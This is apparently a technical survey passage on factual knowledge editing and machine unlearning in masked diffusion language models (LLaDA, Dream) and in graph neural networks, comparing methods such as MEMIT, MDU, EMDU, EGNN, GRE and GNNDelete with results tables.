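A masked diffusion language model always uses the same weights, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, but its input changes as it writes an answer. It starts with a row of mask tokens where the answer should go. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, fills in the positions it is most confident about, and runs again on the partly filled text. It can therefore write "Miami" before "Inter". Its attention lets every token use the words on both sides.

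Training works in the same way. For each text, the training code draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. The model learns to restore the hidden tokens by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the partly masked text.

Most of the experiments use LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion. Both are transformers with the usual residual stream and MLPs, so if editing works differently in them, the likely cause is how they read and generate text. Researchers can also use them to test Sen Sharma and colleagues' conjecture that facts are localized at the subject's last token because models predict from left to right. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream's training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model.

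### The same early site, with a weaker peak

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo paired each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of similar size and equal depth: LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B. They ran ROME's causal tracing on facts with one-token answers that each model already predicted correctly. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first mask.

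All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, in the early to middle layers and mainly in the MLPs. They also had a late site at the answer position, where attention mattered most. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero, found the same early site in LLaDA and Dream.

The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models. Tracing usually gives sharper results for facts a model predicts with high confidence, so Park and Jo compared facts on which the paired models had similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was still only 18 to 57 per cent as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 per cent as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. But part of the difference might come from the test, because with attention in both directions, noise on the subject also reaches the words before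 it, and restoring one token doesn't repair those.

### Editing with MEMIT

To use MEMIT on a diffusion model, Park and Jo put one mask token after the prompt for each token of the new answer. They searched for a value that made the model predict the whole answer from this input. They also read the key with the masks in place, because in a diffusion model the subject's vector can depend on the tokens after it.

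They wrote 500 CounterFact facts in one batch and counted an edit as successful only if the new object appeared in the generated text, a stricter test than the usual comparison of two probabilities. Efficacy was 91 per cent for LLaDA and 97 for Dream, compared with 99 for LLaMA-3 and 100 for Qwen2.5. Generalization was lower, at 56 per cent for LLaDA and 51 for Dream. Specificity hardly changed, but it could not have fallen far, because the unedited models correctly answered fewer than a fifth of the specificity prompts.

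Edits worked best at the subject's last token, but the best layer was less predictable. Tracing and editing scores across layers had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked in many layers that tracing rated as unimportant.

### Why longer answers fail

About 98 per cent of CounterFact's new answers are a single token for LLaDA, so it generates them in one step. Park and Jo also tested longer answers, using 200 facts of each length from KAMEL, a collection of facts from Wikidata. The table shows efficacy in per cent, with and without a remedy they developed.

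| Tokens in answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, with remedy | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The unchanged method fits the new value to one masking pattern, in which the whole answer is hidden. An answer of $N$ tokens has $2^N - 1$ patterns with at least one token hidden, so a four-token answer has 15. A model that fills in one token per step passes through four of these, and the method fits the edit to only the first. A left-to-right model also writes the answer in stages, but its editing loss covers every stage because it scores each token given the ones before it.

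To check this explanation, Park and Jo took edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer, then filled in the correct first token. In 33 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the answer's length, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. Generated answers often contained part of the target. For example, when the target was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", the model might write "dance" or "trit".

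The remedy changes only the search for the value. At each step after the first, the search reveals a random number of the answer's tokens at random positions and has the model predict the rest. It also takes more steps, four times as many for LLaDA. The extra steps alone raised LLaDA's efficacy on four-token answers from 27 to 39 per cent, and adding the partly revealed answers raised it to 73 per cent. With AlphaEdit, the same remedy raised efficacy on these answers from 34 to 91 per cent.

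The problem remained when the model filled in the answer from left to right. The original method succeeded on 25 per cent of four-token answers, and the corrected one on 75 per cent. The original method therefore fails because its search leaves out some patterns, whatever order the model uses to fill in the answer.

The key may also change during generation, because each new token in a diffusion model can alter the subject's vector. In a left-to-right model, the key is fixed because that vector can't depend on the answer that follows. The remedy still computes its key with the answer fully masked, which might explain some of the remaining failures.

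### Keys that depend on the question

Wording also affects the key. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts by replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise to it. In LLaDA, restoring the first layer's attention and the next eight layers' MLPs at the subject's tokens recovered 94 per cent of the lost probability. Restoring the MLPs alone recovered 78 per cent, and restoring the attention alone recovered 24 per cent.

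They then limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. Attention kept 84 per cent of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation, such as "is in downtown", and 21 per cent when they could attend only to each other. The subject's vector therefore contains information about the question before the MLPs look up the fact. In a left-to-right model, this can happen only if the relation words come before the subject. Guo and colleagues call the combined vector a factual access state.

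An edit fitted to one wording may have little effect on another. Multi-View Edit makes many partly masked versions, or views, of a single statement. All of them hide the object, some also hide 40 or 70 per cent of the words expressing the relation, and others add text before or after the statement. The editor averages the keys from these views and searches for one value that works for all of them. It then makes a rank-one change to the MLP in layer 7. To teach the reverse fact, it makes a second set of views that show the new object and hide the subject.

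The editor also needs a key covariance, and one computed from complete text may not suit a model that mostly works with partly masked text. Guo and colleagues therefore took 100,000 passages of Wikipedia text, hid between 15 and 75 per cent of the tokens, and recorded keys only at the visible tokens, since the edited key always belongs to a visible name. On LLaDA, generalization was 59.6 per cent without a covariance, 65.3 with one from complete text and 67.9 with one from masked text. Specificity was 70.9, 72.9 and 73.7 per cent, respectively. Using complete text did little harm here, but these tests cover only facts, and Kwon and colleagues found that mismatched statistics did the most harm in mathematics.

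The next table compares the full method with a version that never hides the words expressing the relation. Scores are percentages. In the first three rows, the model only has to prefer the right answer over another, so these scores aren't comparable with Park and Jo's.

| Test | LLaDA: relation always visible | LLaDA: full method | Dream: relation always visible | Dream: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
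| CounterFact generalization | 53.7 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 99.2 |
| CounterFact specificity | 57.1 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| Reverse questions (BAKE) | 42.0 | 63.2 | 73.0 | 83.6 |
| Reworded open questions, at least partly right (QAEdit) | 23.3 | 25.5 | 33.1 | 39.3 |

The gains don't come simply from using more views. With the number of views held equal, LLaDA's generalization was still 66.9 per cent.

For the reverse questions, both versions included the second set of views. Without them, LLaDA scored about 22 per cent and Dream about 20, the same as before the edit. Bidirectional attention allows a model to answer a reverse question, but an edit made in only one direction doesn't supply the answer. Guo and colleagues measured what fraction of an edit's full change each question activates. For reverse questions in LLaDA, it was 0.08 when the edit had only a forward key and 0.56 when it also had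 a reverse key.

Open questions were much harder. The test used 2,272 questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing. After editing, the models still answered most reworded questions wrongly, and only 12.6 per cent of LLaDA's answers and 20.2 per cent of Dream's were fully correct. Hiding the relation's words raised LLaDA's score, which gives half credit for partly correct answers, from 0.175 to 0.187. Adding the partly revealed answers from Park and Jo's remedy raised it to 0.352. The change of masking pattern during generation therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle for LLaDA than the change of wording.

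### Unlearning without next-token probabilities

Gradient ascent and NPO both need the probability of the unwanted answer. A left-to-right model gives it exactly, as the product of its next-token probabilities. A masked diffusion model predicts hidden tokens under one masking pattern at a time and has no fixed order in which to multiply the predictions. The usual substitute is the training loss on the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

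$$L(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_t)\right] \ \ge\ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $y_t$ is the partly masked answer.

The inequality helps in ordinary training, because a low $L$ guarantees a high probability for the answer. In unlearning, however, $L$ can rise even if the answer's true probability stays the same. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) points out that the choice of masks also matters, because forgotten content might still be recoverable under masking patterns that the loss didn't cover.

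*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* instead gives the model a definite target, which it calls the anchor. This is the original model's prediction when the prompt is hidden. The method, MDU, minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_t)\ \middle\|\ \tfrac{1}{Z}\, p_0(\cdot \mid \text{hidden prompt}, y_t)^{\tau}\right)$$

at each masked position of the answer. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, $p_0$ is the original model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\tau = 1$, the model learns to answer as if it hadn't seen the question. With $\tau = 0$, the target gives every token the same probability. (Setting $\eta = 0$ in ESD, the method for image diffusion, gives a target of the same kind as $\tau = 1$.)

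The anchor has the form of an answer without the fact. In one TOFU example, the correct answer was "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa". Given only "The author's full name is" and masks, the original model filled in a different name, Rizvi Alvi.

The tests used TOFU's forget10 level (20 authors to forget) and ten people from RWKU. Each cell below gives two scores, in per cent, for overlap with the reference answers. The first is for the forgotten material, where lower is better, and the second is for material to keep, where higher is better. The material to keep is the other invented authors for TOFU and related subjects for RWKU, where training used no retain set.

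| Method | TOFU, LLaDA | TOFU, Dream | RWKU, LLaDA | RWKU, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4 / 87.0 | 95.4 / 96.6 | 48.8 / 55.1 | 41.8 / 50.4 |
| NPO, adapted | 37.2 / 72.6 | 36.1 / 74.2 | 8.5 / 25.2 | 19.3 / 42.0 |
| MDU, $\tau = 0$ | 6.9 / 86.8 | 19.1 / 90.4 | 1.5 / 33.0 | 16.8 / 39.5 |
| MDU, $\tau = 0.5$ | 9.8 / 85.3 | 15.8 / 93.1 | 5.3 / 34.5 | 21.5 / 46.2 |
| MDU, $\tau = 1$ | 3.4 / 51.1 | 19.9 / 90.3 | 10.8 / 43.1 | 26.2 / 47.5 |

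On TOFU, MDU both forgot more and kept more than NPO in every case except LLaDA with $\tau = 1$. The MDU paper describes a smooth trade-off in which a low $\tau$ makes the model forget more and a high $\tau$ makes it keep more. The RWKU scores roughly fit this, but the TOFU scores don't. On LLaDA, $\tau = 1$ gave the least overlap with the forgotten answers and did the most damage to the retained ones.

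With $\tau = 0$, the model often answers questions about the forgotten authors with broken text. With $\tau = 1$, its answers are usually fluent but can be wrong. For example, it named Bruce Willis instead of Bruce Lee as the star of *Enter the Dragon*.

### Two changes to the objective

Garber and Tirer found two weaknesses in MDU. One is that it hides the whole prompt from the anchor but only some of the answer. If "Yun-Hwa" stays visible, the original model may be able to guess "Hsiao", and the target then contains part of what the model should forget. Garber and Tirer's version, EMDU, hides the entire answer from the anchor.

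The other weakness is the direction of the KL divergence. Let $q$ be the model's current distribution over tokens and $p$ the anchor's. The gradients for the score (logit) of token $j$ are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{MDU, } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p):&\quad q_j\left[\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right] \\
\text{EMDU, } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q):&\quad q_j - p_j .
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens and the anchor gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model gives the memorised token 0.99, MDU's gradient is about 0.045 and EMDU's is 0.49. At 0.999, they are about 0.007 and 0.499. MDU's gradient therefore shrinks as the memorised token's probability approaches 1, which is when unlearning is most needed.

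LLaDA showed this pattern on TOFU. Before unlearning, it gave the right token a probability above 0.9 at 92 per cent of the tested positions. After nine epochs (passes through the data), this share had fallen to 35.5 per cent with MDU's direction and 8.5 per cent with the reverse direction. Both shares had levelled off, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

The next table gives Garber and Tirer's results in the same form, with $\tau = 1$ for both MDU and EMDU.

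| Method | TOFU, LLaDA | TOFU, Dream | RWKU, LLaDA | RWKU, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.2 / 80.8 | 93.1 / 94.4 | 48.4 / 53.5 | 42.5 / 50.2 |
| NPO, adapted | 23.1 / 62.2 | 3.9 / 79.7 | 16.0 / 46.3 | 13.6 / 34.1 |
| MDU, rerun | 11.3 / 46.7 | 25.8 / 39.4 | 32.0 / 44.1 | 26.6 / 32.8 |
| EMDU | 3.0 / 80.2 | 0.0 / 85.5 | 12.0 / 48.6 | 10.4 / 38.2 |

MDU did much worse in this rerun than in the original paper, especially on Dream, where its score on retained authors was 39.4 per cent instead of 90.3. Garber and Tirer used the official code and suggested settings, but say the release was incomplete and included no trained models. The original models' scores differ too, so only comparisons within each table are reliable.

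On TOFU, EMDU needed both to hide the full answer and to reverse the divergence. Hiding the full answer alone reduced LLaDA's forget score to 3.2 per cent, but it also reduced the retain score to 40.9 per cent. Reversing the divergence alone gave scores of 3.1 and 64.4 per cent. EMDU was less successful at protecting related knowledge in Dream. On reworded and reasoning questions about subjects related to the RWKU targets, Dream's score fell from 36.1 to 15.2 per cent with EMDU, but only to 31.0 per cent with NPO.

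EMDU's very low forget scores on TOFU come largely from empty answers. LLaDA gave no answer to 72 per cent of questions about forgotten authors, and Dream gave none to 99 per cent. On the other TOFU questions, at most 0.5 per cent of answers were empty. Garber and Tirer consider an empty answer safer than a fluent one, which might leak the fact or invent a false one. That is a good reason to prefer empty answers in deployment, but a model trained only on the other 180 authors would probably guess an answer in its usual style, so a blank could reveal whom the model had been made to forget. Comparing the model with a retrained one could reveal this difference, which word overlap can't detect.

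### What this says about left-to-right prediction

Unlike in a left-to-right model, every token of a subject's name in LLaDA has access to the whole name. Tracing still finds the strongest effect at the name's last token, and editing still works best there, so left-to-right prediction can't be the only reason that token matters most.

Dream adds little to this evidence because its weights came from a left-to-right model, and further training may not have changed where recall happens. Its early peak was closer in height to its partner's than LLaDA's was to its own partner's, which would be expected if Dream had inherited the location. Of the three other diffusion models that Park and Jo tested, DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT also started from left-to-right models, and LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA, so LLaDA is the only independent case. DiffuGPT was also an exception to the pattern,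 since its tracing peak was at the subject's first token, although edits still worked best at the last.

Reading order may still sharpen the localization. LLaDA's peak was much weaker than LLaMA-3's, and editing depended less on the last token. On 1,000 facts reserved for this test, Guo and colleagues found that edits to LLaDA at the subject's first token worked on the original prompt 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98.2 per cent at the last token. The difference was larger on reworded prompts, at 67.6 and 82.1 per cent. When they masked the subject and showed the object, recall moved to the object's tokens, so its location depends on which name is unmasked.

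LLaDA and LLaMA-3 were also trained on different data, so a cleaner test would be to train three small models on the same text, one predicting from left to right, one from right to left and one filling in masks. If reading order determines where recall happens, the right-to-left model should recall facts at the subject's first token, because that is where it finishes reading the name.

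## Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about connected items, such as papers that cite each other or products that people buy together. Each item is a node, and each connection is an edge. Most of the experiments below use node classification, in which the network assigns every node a class, such as a paper's subject. Editing then means correcting the class the network assigns to one node, and unlearning means removing the influence of chosen nodes, edges or features.

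### Message passing

A GNN layer averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. In the common graph convolutional network (GCN), the layer is

$$H^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde{A} H^{l} W^{l}),$$

where each row of $H^l$ is one node's vector and $\tilde{A}$ holds the averaging weights. This step is called message passing. After two layers, a prediction depends on every node within two edges. The same matrix $W^l$ serves all nodes.

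In a toy graph, paper A is linked to B, B to C, and D to nothing. A single layer takes the unweighted average of each node's features and its neighbors' features, and a weight vector $w$ turns each average into a score. To raise A's score by 1, gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction of A's average, adding $(1, 1, 0)$.

| Node | Features | Average | Change in score | Change if the network ignored edges |
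|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

D changes because it has A's features and uses the same weights, although no edge leads to it. B and C change because averaging has made their vectors overlap with A's. In general, if $a_i$ is the average for node $i$, raising node $j$'s score by 1 changes node $i$'s score by $a_i^{T}a_j / a_j^{T}a_j$.

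Deletion has a different problem. If A leaves the graph, B's average becomes $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$, but training fitted the weights to the old average, a third of which came from A. Removing A's own term from the training loss therefore doesn't remove all of A's influence on the weights.

### What it costs to correct one node

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, measured how much correcting one prediction damages a network. They trained each network on a graph of training nodes only, picked a misclassified node from outside that graph, and ran gradient descent on the node until the prediction was right. The table gives test accuracy before and after one correction, averaged over 50 trials. GraphSAGE is another GNN, and the MLP sees only each node's own features.

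| Dataset | GCN (%) | GraphSAGE (%) | MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 89.4 → 84.4 | 86.6 → 82.1 | 71.8 → 68.3 |
| Flickr (images) | 51.2 → 13.9 | 49.0 → 17.2 | 46.8 → 36.7 |
| Reddit (posts) | 95.5 → 75.2 | 96.6 → 55.9 | 72.4 → 69.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 70.2 → 23.7 | 68.4 → 19.1 | 52.7 → 45.2 |

Every correction worked, but on Flickr and ogbn-arxiv the edited GNNs did worse than an edited MLP. The damage also depended heavily on which node was corrected, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the GCN on ogbn-arxiv.

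Fine-tuning changes weights that act on all nodes at once, as D shows, so it is slightly misleading to say, as Liu and colleagues do, that the edit propagates through the graph. The graph matters because it makes the nodes' vectors more alike. Liu and colleagues' analysis of a one-layer network supports this reading, since the disturbance there depends on how much the averaged features overlap. They also found that small random changes to the weights altered a GNN's outputs much more than an MLP's.

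More message passing doesn't always cause more damage. A four-layer GCN on Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers, lost 3.3 points, while a two-layer GCN on Amazon Photo, a network of products, lost 65. Coauthor-CS has 6,805 features per node, compared with 745 for Amazon Photo, and the extra features may leave more room for distinct keys.

### An attached network that ignores the graph

Liu and colleagues' remedy, EGNN, freezes the GNN and attaches a small MLP. For a node with features $x_v$ and GNN output $h_v$, the new output is

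$$h_v + g(x_v),$$

where $g$ is the MLP. A short preparatory phase trains $g$ to classify nodes without moving the combined output far from $h_v$. Each correction then changes only $g$.

In the toy graph, this would spare B and C but not D. The attached MLP did less damage than the stand-alone MLP in the table above, presumably because the frozen GNN still determines most predictions. Repeated corrections remained difficult. On ogbn-arxiv, GraphSAGE lost 0.6 points after one edit and up to 20 over a sequence of edits.

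EGNN adds a module and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it is an extension-based method, like those that store corrections beside a language model. Its success shows that correcting a GNN's output can take little computation, but it doesn't show that the GNN's own weights can be edited.

### Gradient rewiring

GRE, the method in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), changes the existing weights. Jiang, Liu and colleagues observed that the training loss rises steeply as the loss on the corrected node falls, and that it rises faster in GNNs than in an MLP. GRE stores the gradient of the training loss before editing. If a step that corrects the node would also raise the training loss, GRE removes the conflicting part of the correction's gradient, using the same projection that Cai and colleagues use in unlearning. It then scales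 the result down to limit the step size. The paper's printed solution has the opposite sign, which would make the conflict worse, but its derivation leads to this projection. GRE+ splits the training nodes into a few groups and avoids conflict with each group's gradient.

The next table gives the loss of test accuracy after one correction to a GCN, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | GRE+ | EGNN |
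|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Amazon Photo | 65.1 | 43.9 | 2.4 |
| Amazon Computers | 43.1 | 40.3 | 2.3 |
| Flickr | 37.3 | 28.1 | 6.3 |
| Reddit | 20.3 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 46.5 | 35.9 | 2.7 |

Jiang and colleagues seem to have swapped the Reddit and ogbn-arxiv results for GRE+. Accuracy after editing plus the accuracy lost should equal the model's starting accuracy, which is 96 on Reddit and 70 on ogbn-arxiv, but the reported figures add up to 70 for Reddit and 96 for ogbn-arxiv. The table above switches the results back.

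GRE+ helped on every graph, but most of the damage remained on all of them except Cora. One likely reason is that its constraint covers only the first-order effect of a step. In a well-trained network the training gradient is close to zero, so much of the damage should come from curvature, which the constraint ignores. GRE+ worked better when Jiang and colleagues applied it to EGNN's attached MLP, where the damage on Amazon Photo disappeared.

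Nobody seems to have published a direct successor in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest work, *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs*, Tomeh and Attali (2026) repair a frozen GNN's predictions in general instead of correcting chosen nodes. Across eight datasets and eight GNN designs, learning to reweight the neighbours' messages raised mean accuracy from 62.6 to 63.8 per cent. Learning to shift the output directly raised it to 65.3 per cent, or to 64.6 when the shift used no information about the set of messages. As with EGNN, most of the improvement came from an add-on that bypasses message passing.

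### Do shared weights rule out a precise edit?

An edit to shared weights can do less damage than this. In the toy graph, adding $(0, 2, -2)$ to $w$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$ raises A's score by 1 and leaves the scores of B, C and D unchanged. This is AlphaEdit's null-space idea, with the averaged vectors as keys. It protects only B, C and D, and the score of a new unconnected node with features $(0, 1, 0)$ would rise by 2.

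An exact solution is unlikely on a real graph. In ogbn-arxiv, for example, the keys of the 169,343 nodes probably span all 128 feature directions, so an editor could only reduce the average disturbance, as ROME does with its key covariance. The experiments on GNNs compared only gradient methods, and nobody seems to have tried a ROME-style edit. Convolutional kernels are also applied at every location in an image, and Bau and colleagues sharply reduced side effects there by restricting the edit's direction. This is difficult in a GNN because averaging makes related nodes' keys similar. Reusing a block at several depths is a different case, since the same weights process the same token repeatedly.

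### GNNDelete

*GNNDelete* (Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for deleting an edge. Deleted-edge consistency requires the model to treat the two endpoints like any unconnected pair. Neighbourhood influence requires the deletion to leave the representations of nearby nodes unchanged. The method deletes a node by deleting all of its edges.

GNNDelete freezes the GNN and inserts a small trainable matrix, the deletion operator, after each layer. The operator acts only on nodes near the deleted edge. If $h$ is a node's original vector and $h'$ the vector after the operator, training minimises, for a deleted edge between $u$ and $v$,

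$$\lambda\,\lVert [h'_u; h'_v] - [h_p; h_q]\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\sum_{w}\lVert h'_w - h_w\rVert^2,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are random nodes and $w$ runs over the neighbourhood. The number of new parameters doesn't grow with the graph, and on the WordNet18 graph the method was 12.3 times as fast as retraining.

The second requirement can conflict with unlearning. In the toy graph, a model retrained without A would compute a different vector for B, so keeping B's old vector as the target preserves part of what A contributed.

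Cheng and colleagues tested GNNDelete mainly on predicting edges. After they deleted 2.5 per cent of the edges of DBLP, a citation graph, a GCN with GNNDelete scored 0.934 on held-out edges and a retrained GCN scored 0.964 (the score is the chance of ranking a true edge above a false one). GNNDelete scored 0.748 at telling deleted edges from remaining ones, and the retrained model scored 0.506. They count this as beating retraining, but it is a failure if the goal is to match a model that never saw the edges. Such a model still assigns a high probability to many deleted edges, and marking them as unlikely could reveal what someone asked to delete. *Unlink to Unlearn* (2024) describes a related fault, over-forgetting, in which GNNDelete changes predictions for retained edges far more than retraining does.

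With $\lambda = 0$, the operator only has to leave the neighbourhood unchanged, yet the scores were 0.964 and 0.492, almost the same as after retraining. This test therefore can't distinguish a retrained model from one that has hardly changed.

### Retraining on partitions

*Graph Unlearning* (2021) introduced GraphEraser, which splits the training graph into shards, trains a separate GNN on each and combines their predictions. After a deletion, only the affected shard needs retraining. Random splitting would cut many edges, so GraphEraser groups nodes by their connections or by the similarity of their features. It also keeps the shards about equal in size so that none is slow to retrain.

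Retraining only the affected shards saves less work as deletion requests accumulate. With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining 5 per cent of them, but 20 random deletions affect about 13 shards on average, or 64 per cent. Messages also can't pass between shards. In Cheng and colleagues' test on DBLP, GraphEraser scored 0.527 on held-out edges, close to chance, though predicting edges is a severe test for GraphEraser because it removes the edges between shards.

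### Certified removal

Certified removal updates the existing weights and bounds how far the result can differ from retraining. Training involves randomness, so the guarantee compares probabilities. For any set $T$ of possible weights,

$$P(\theta_{\text{unlearned}} \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(\theta_{\text{retrained}} \in T) + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one than under the other.

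*Certified Graph Unlearning* (2022) extends certified unlearning to node, edge and feature removal in simplified GNNs, which repeatedly average each node's features with its neighbors' and then apply a linear classifier. With a suitable loss, the classifier has a unique best solution, so one can bound the error of an approximate update and mask the remaining error with random noise. This guarantee does not cover ordinary GNNs, which have no such unique solution.

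*GIF* (2023) drops the guarantee so that it can cover more kinds of GNN. It estimates the weight change with an influence function that also accounts for the altered inputs of neighbouring nodes. There can be many such nodes. *Adaptive Graph Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing 1 per cent of nodes affected over 70 per cent of the others in two Amazon graphs.

The methods differ in whether they touch the original weights.

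| Method | What changes | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, GRE | All the GNN's weights | Edited |
| EGNN | An attached MLP | Frozen |
| GNNDelete | Operators inserted after each layer | Frozen |
| GraphEraser | The model for each affected shard | Retrained |
| Certified removal, GIF | Weights, by a calculated update | Edited |

Freezing the original weights is a more serious weakness in unlearning than in editing. Anyone with the model's files can remove GNNDelete's operators and recover the original GNN.

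### Tests of edge unlearning

In *Lethe*, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods after removing 5 per cent of edges. Their most discriminating attack, link stealing, infers that two nodes were connected if the model makes similar predictions for them. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. The table shows results for GCNs when the removed edges lay in well-connected parts of the graph. Unlink to Unlearn removes the edges from the graph and leaves the weights unchanged.

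| Model | Amazon Photo: accuracy (%) | Attack | DBLP: accuracy (%) | Attack | ogbn-arxiv: accuracy (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8 | 0.639 | 82.5 | 0.733 | 53.1 | 0.833 |
| Retrained | 90.3 | 0.635 | 83.1 | 0.729 | 53.3 | 0.833 |
| Unlink to Unlearn | 91.0 | 0.639 | 82.5 | 0.733 | 53.3 | 0.833 |
| GNNDelete | 34.6 | 0.530 | 75.6 | 0.865 | 22.6 | 0.682 |

GNNDelete badly damaged the model on two of these graphs. D'Angelo and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark of node unlearning found the same collapse. But they tested node classification, while Cheng and colleagues' main results are for edge prediction, so the settings may not have suited the task.

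The certified methods were slower than retraining on most of the graphs. Despite their guarantee, they also didn't resemble the benchmark's retrained model. On Amazon Photo, one certified method scored 92.4 per cent, while the retrained linear model scored 85.7 per cent. This is probably because the certified method trains its own classifier, and its guarantee is relative to retraining that classifier.

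D'Angelo and colleagues treat an attack score of 0.5 as ideal, but attacks on the retrained models, which were trained without the removed edges, scored up to 0.833. Papers that cite each other tend to share a subject, so a model can give them similar predictions without having memorized the citation. The same problem arises for edges in sparse parts of the graph, which D'Angelo and colleagues call highly exposed. Another attack, LinkTeller, scored 0.748 on the original DBLP model and 0.749 on the retrained one.

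All the attacks ran on the graph without the removed edges, so they could only detect what the weights had kept. The original and retrained models scored almost the same on these graphs, so either the weights kept very little about individual edges or the attacks are too weak to detect it. Invented edges would help to separate these explanations, much as invented authors do in TOFU. One could link random pairs of unrelated nodes before training and then remove those links. A retrained model could not guess them, so an attack that beat chance on the original model would have detected links memorized in its weights, and unlearning would have something definite to remove.
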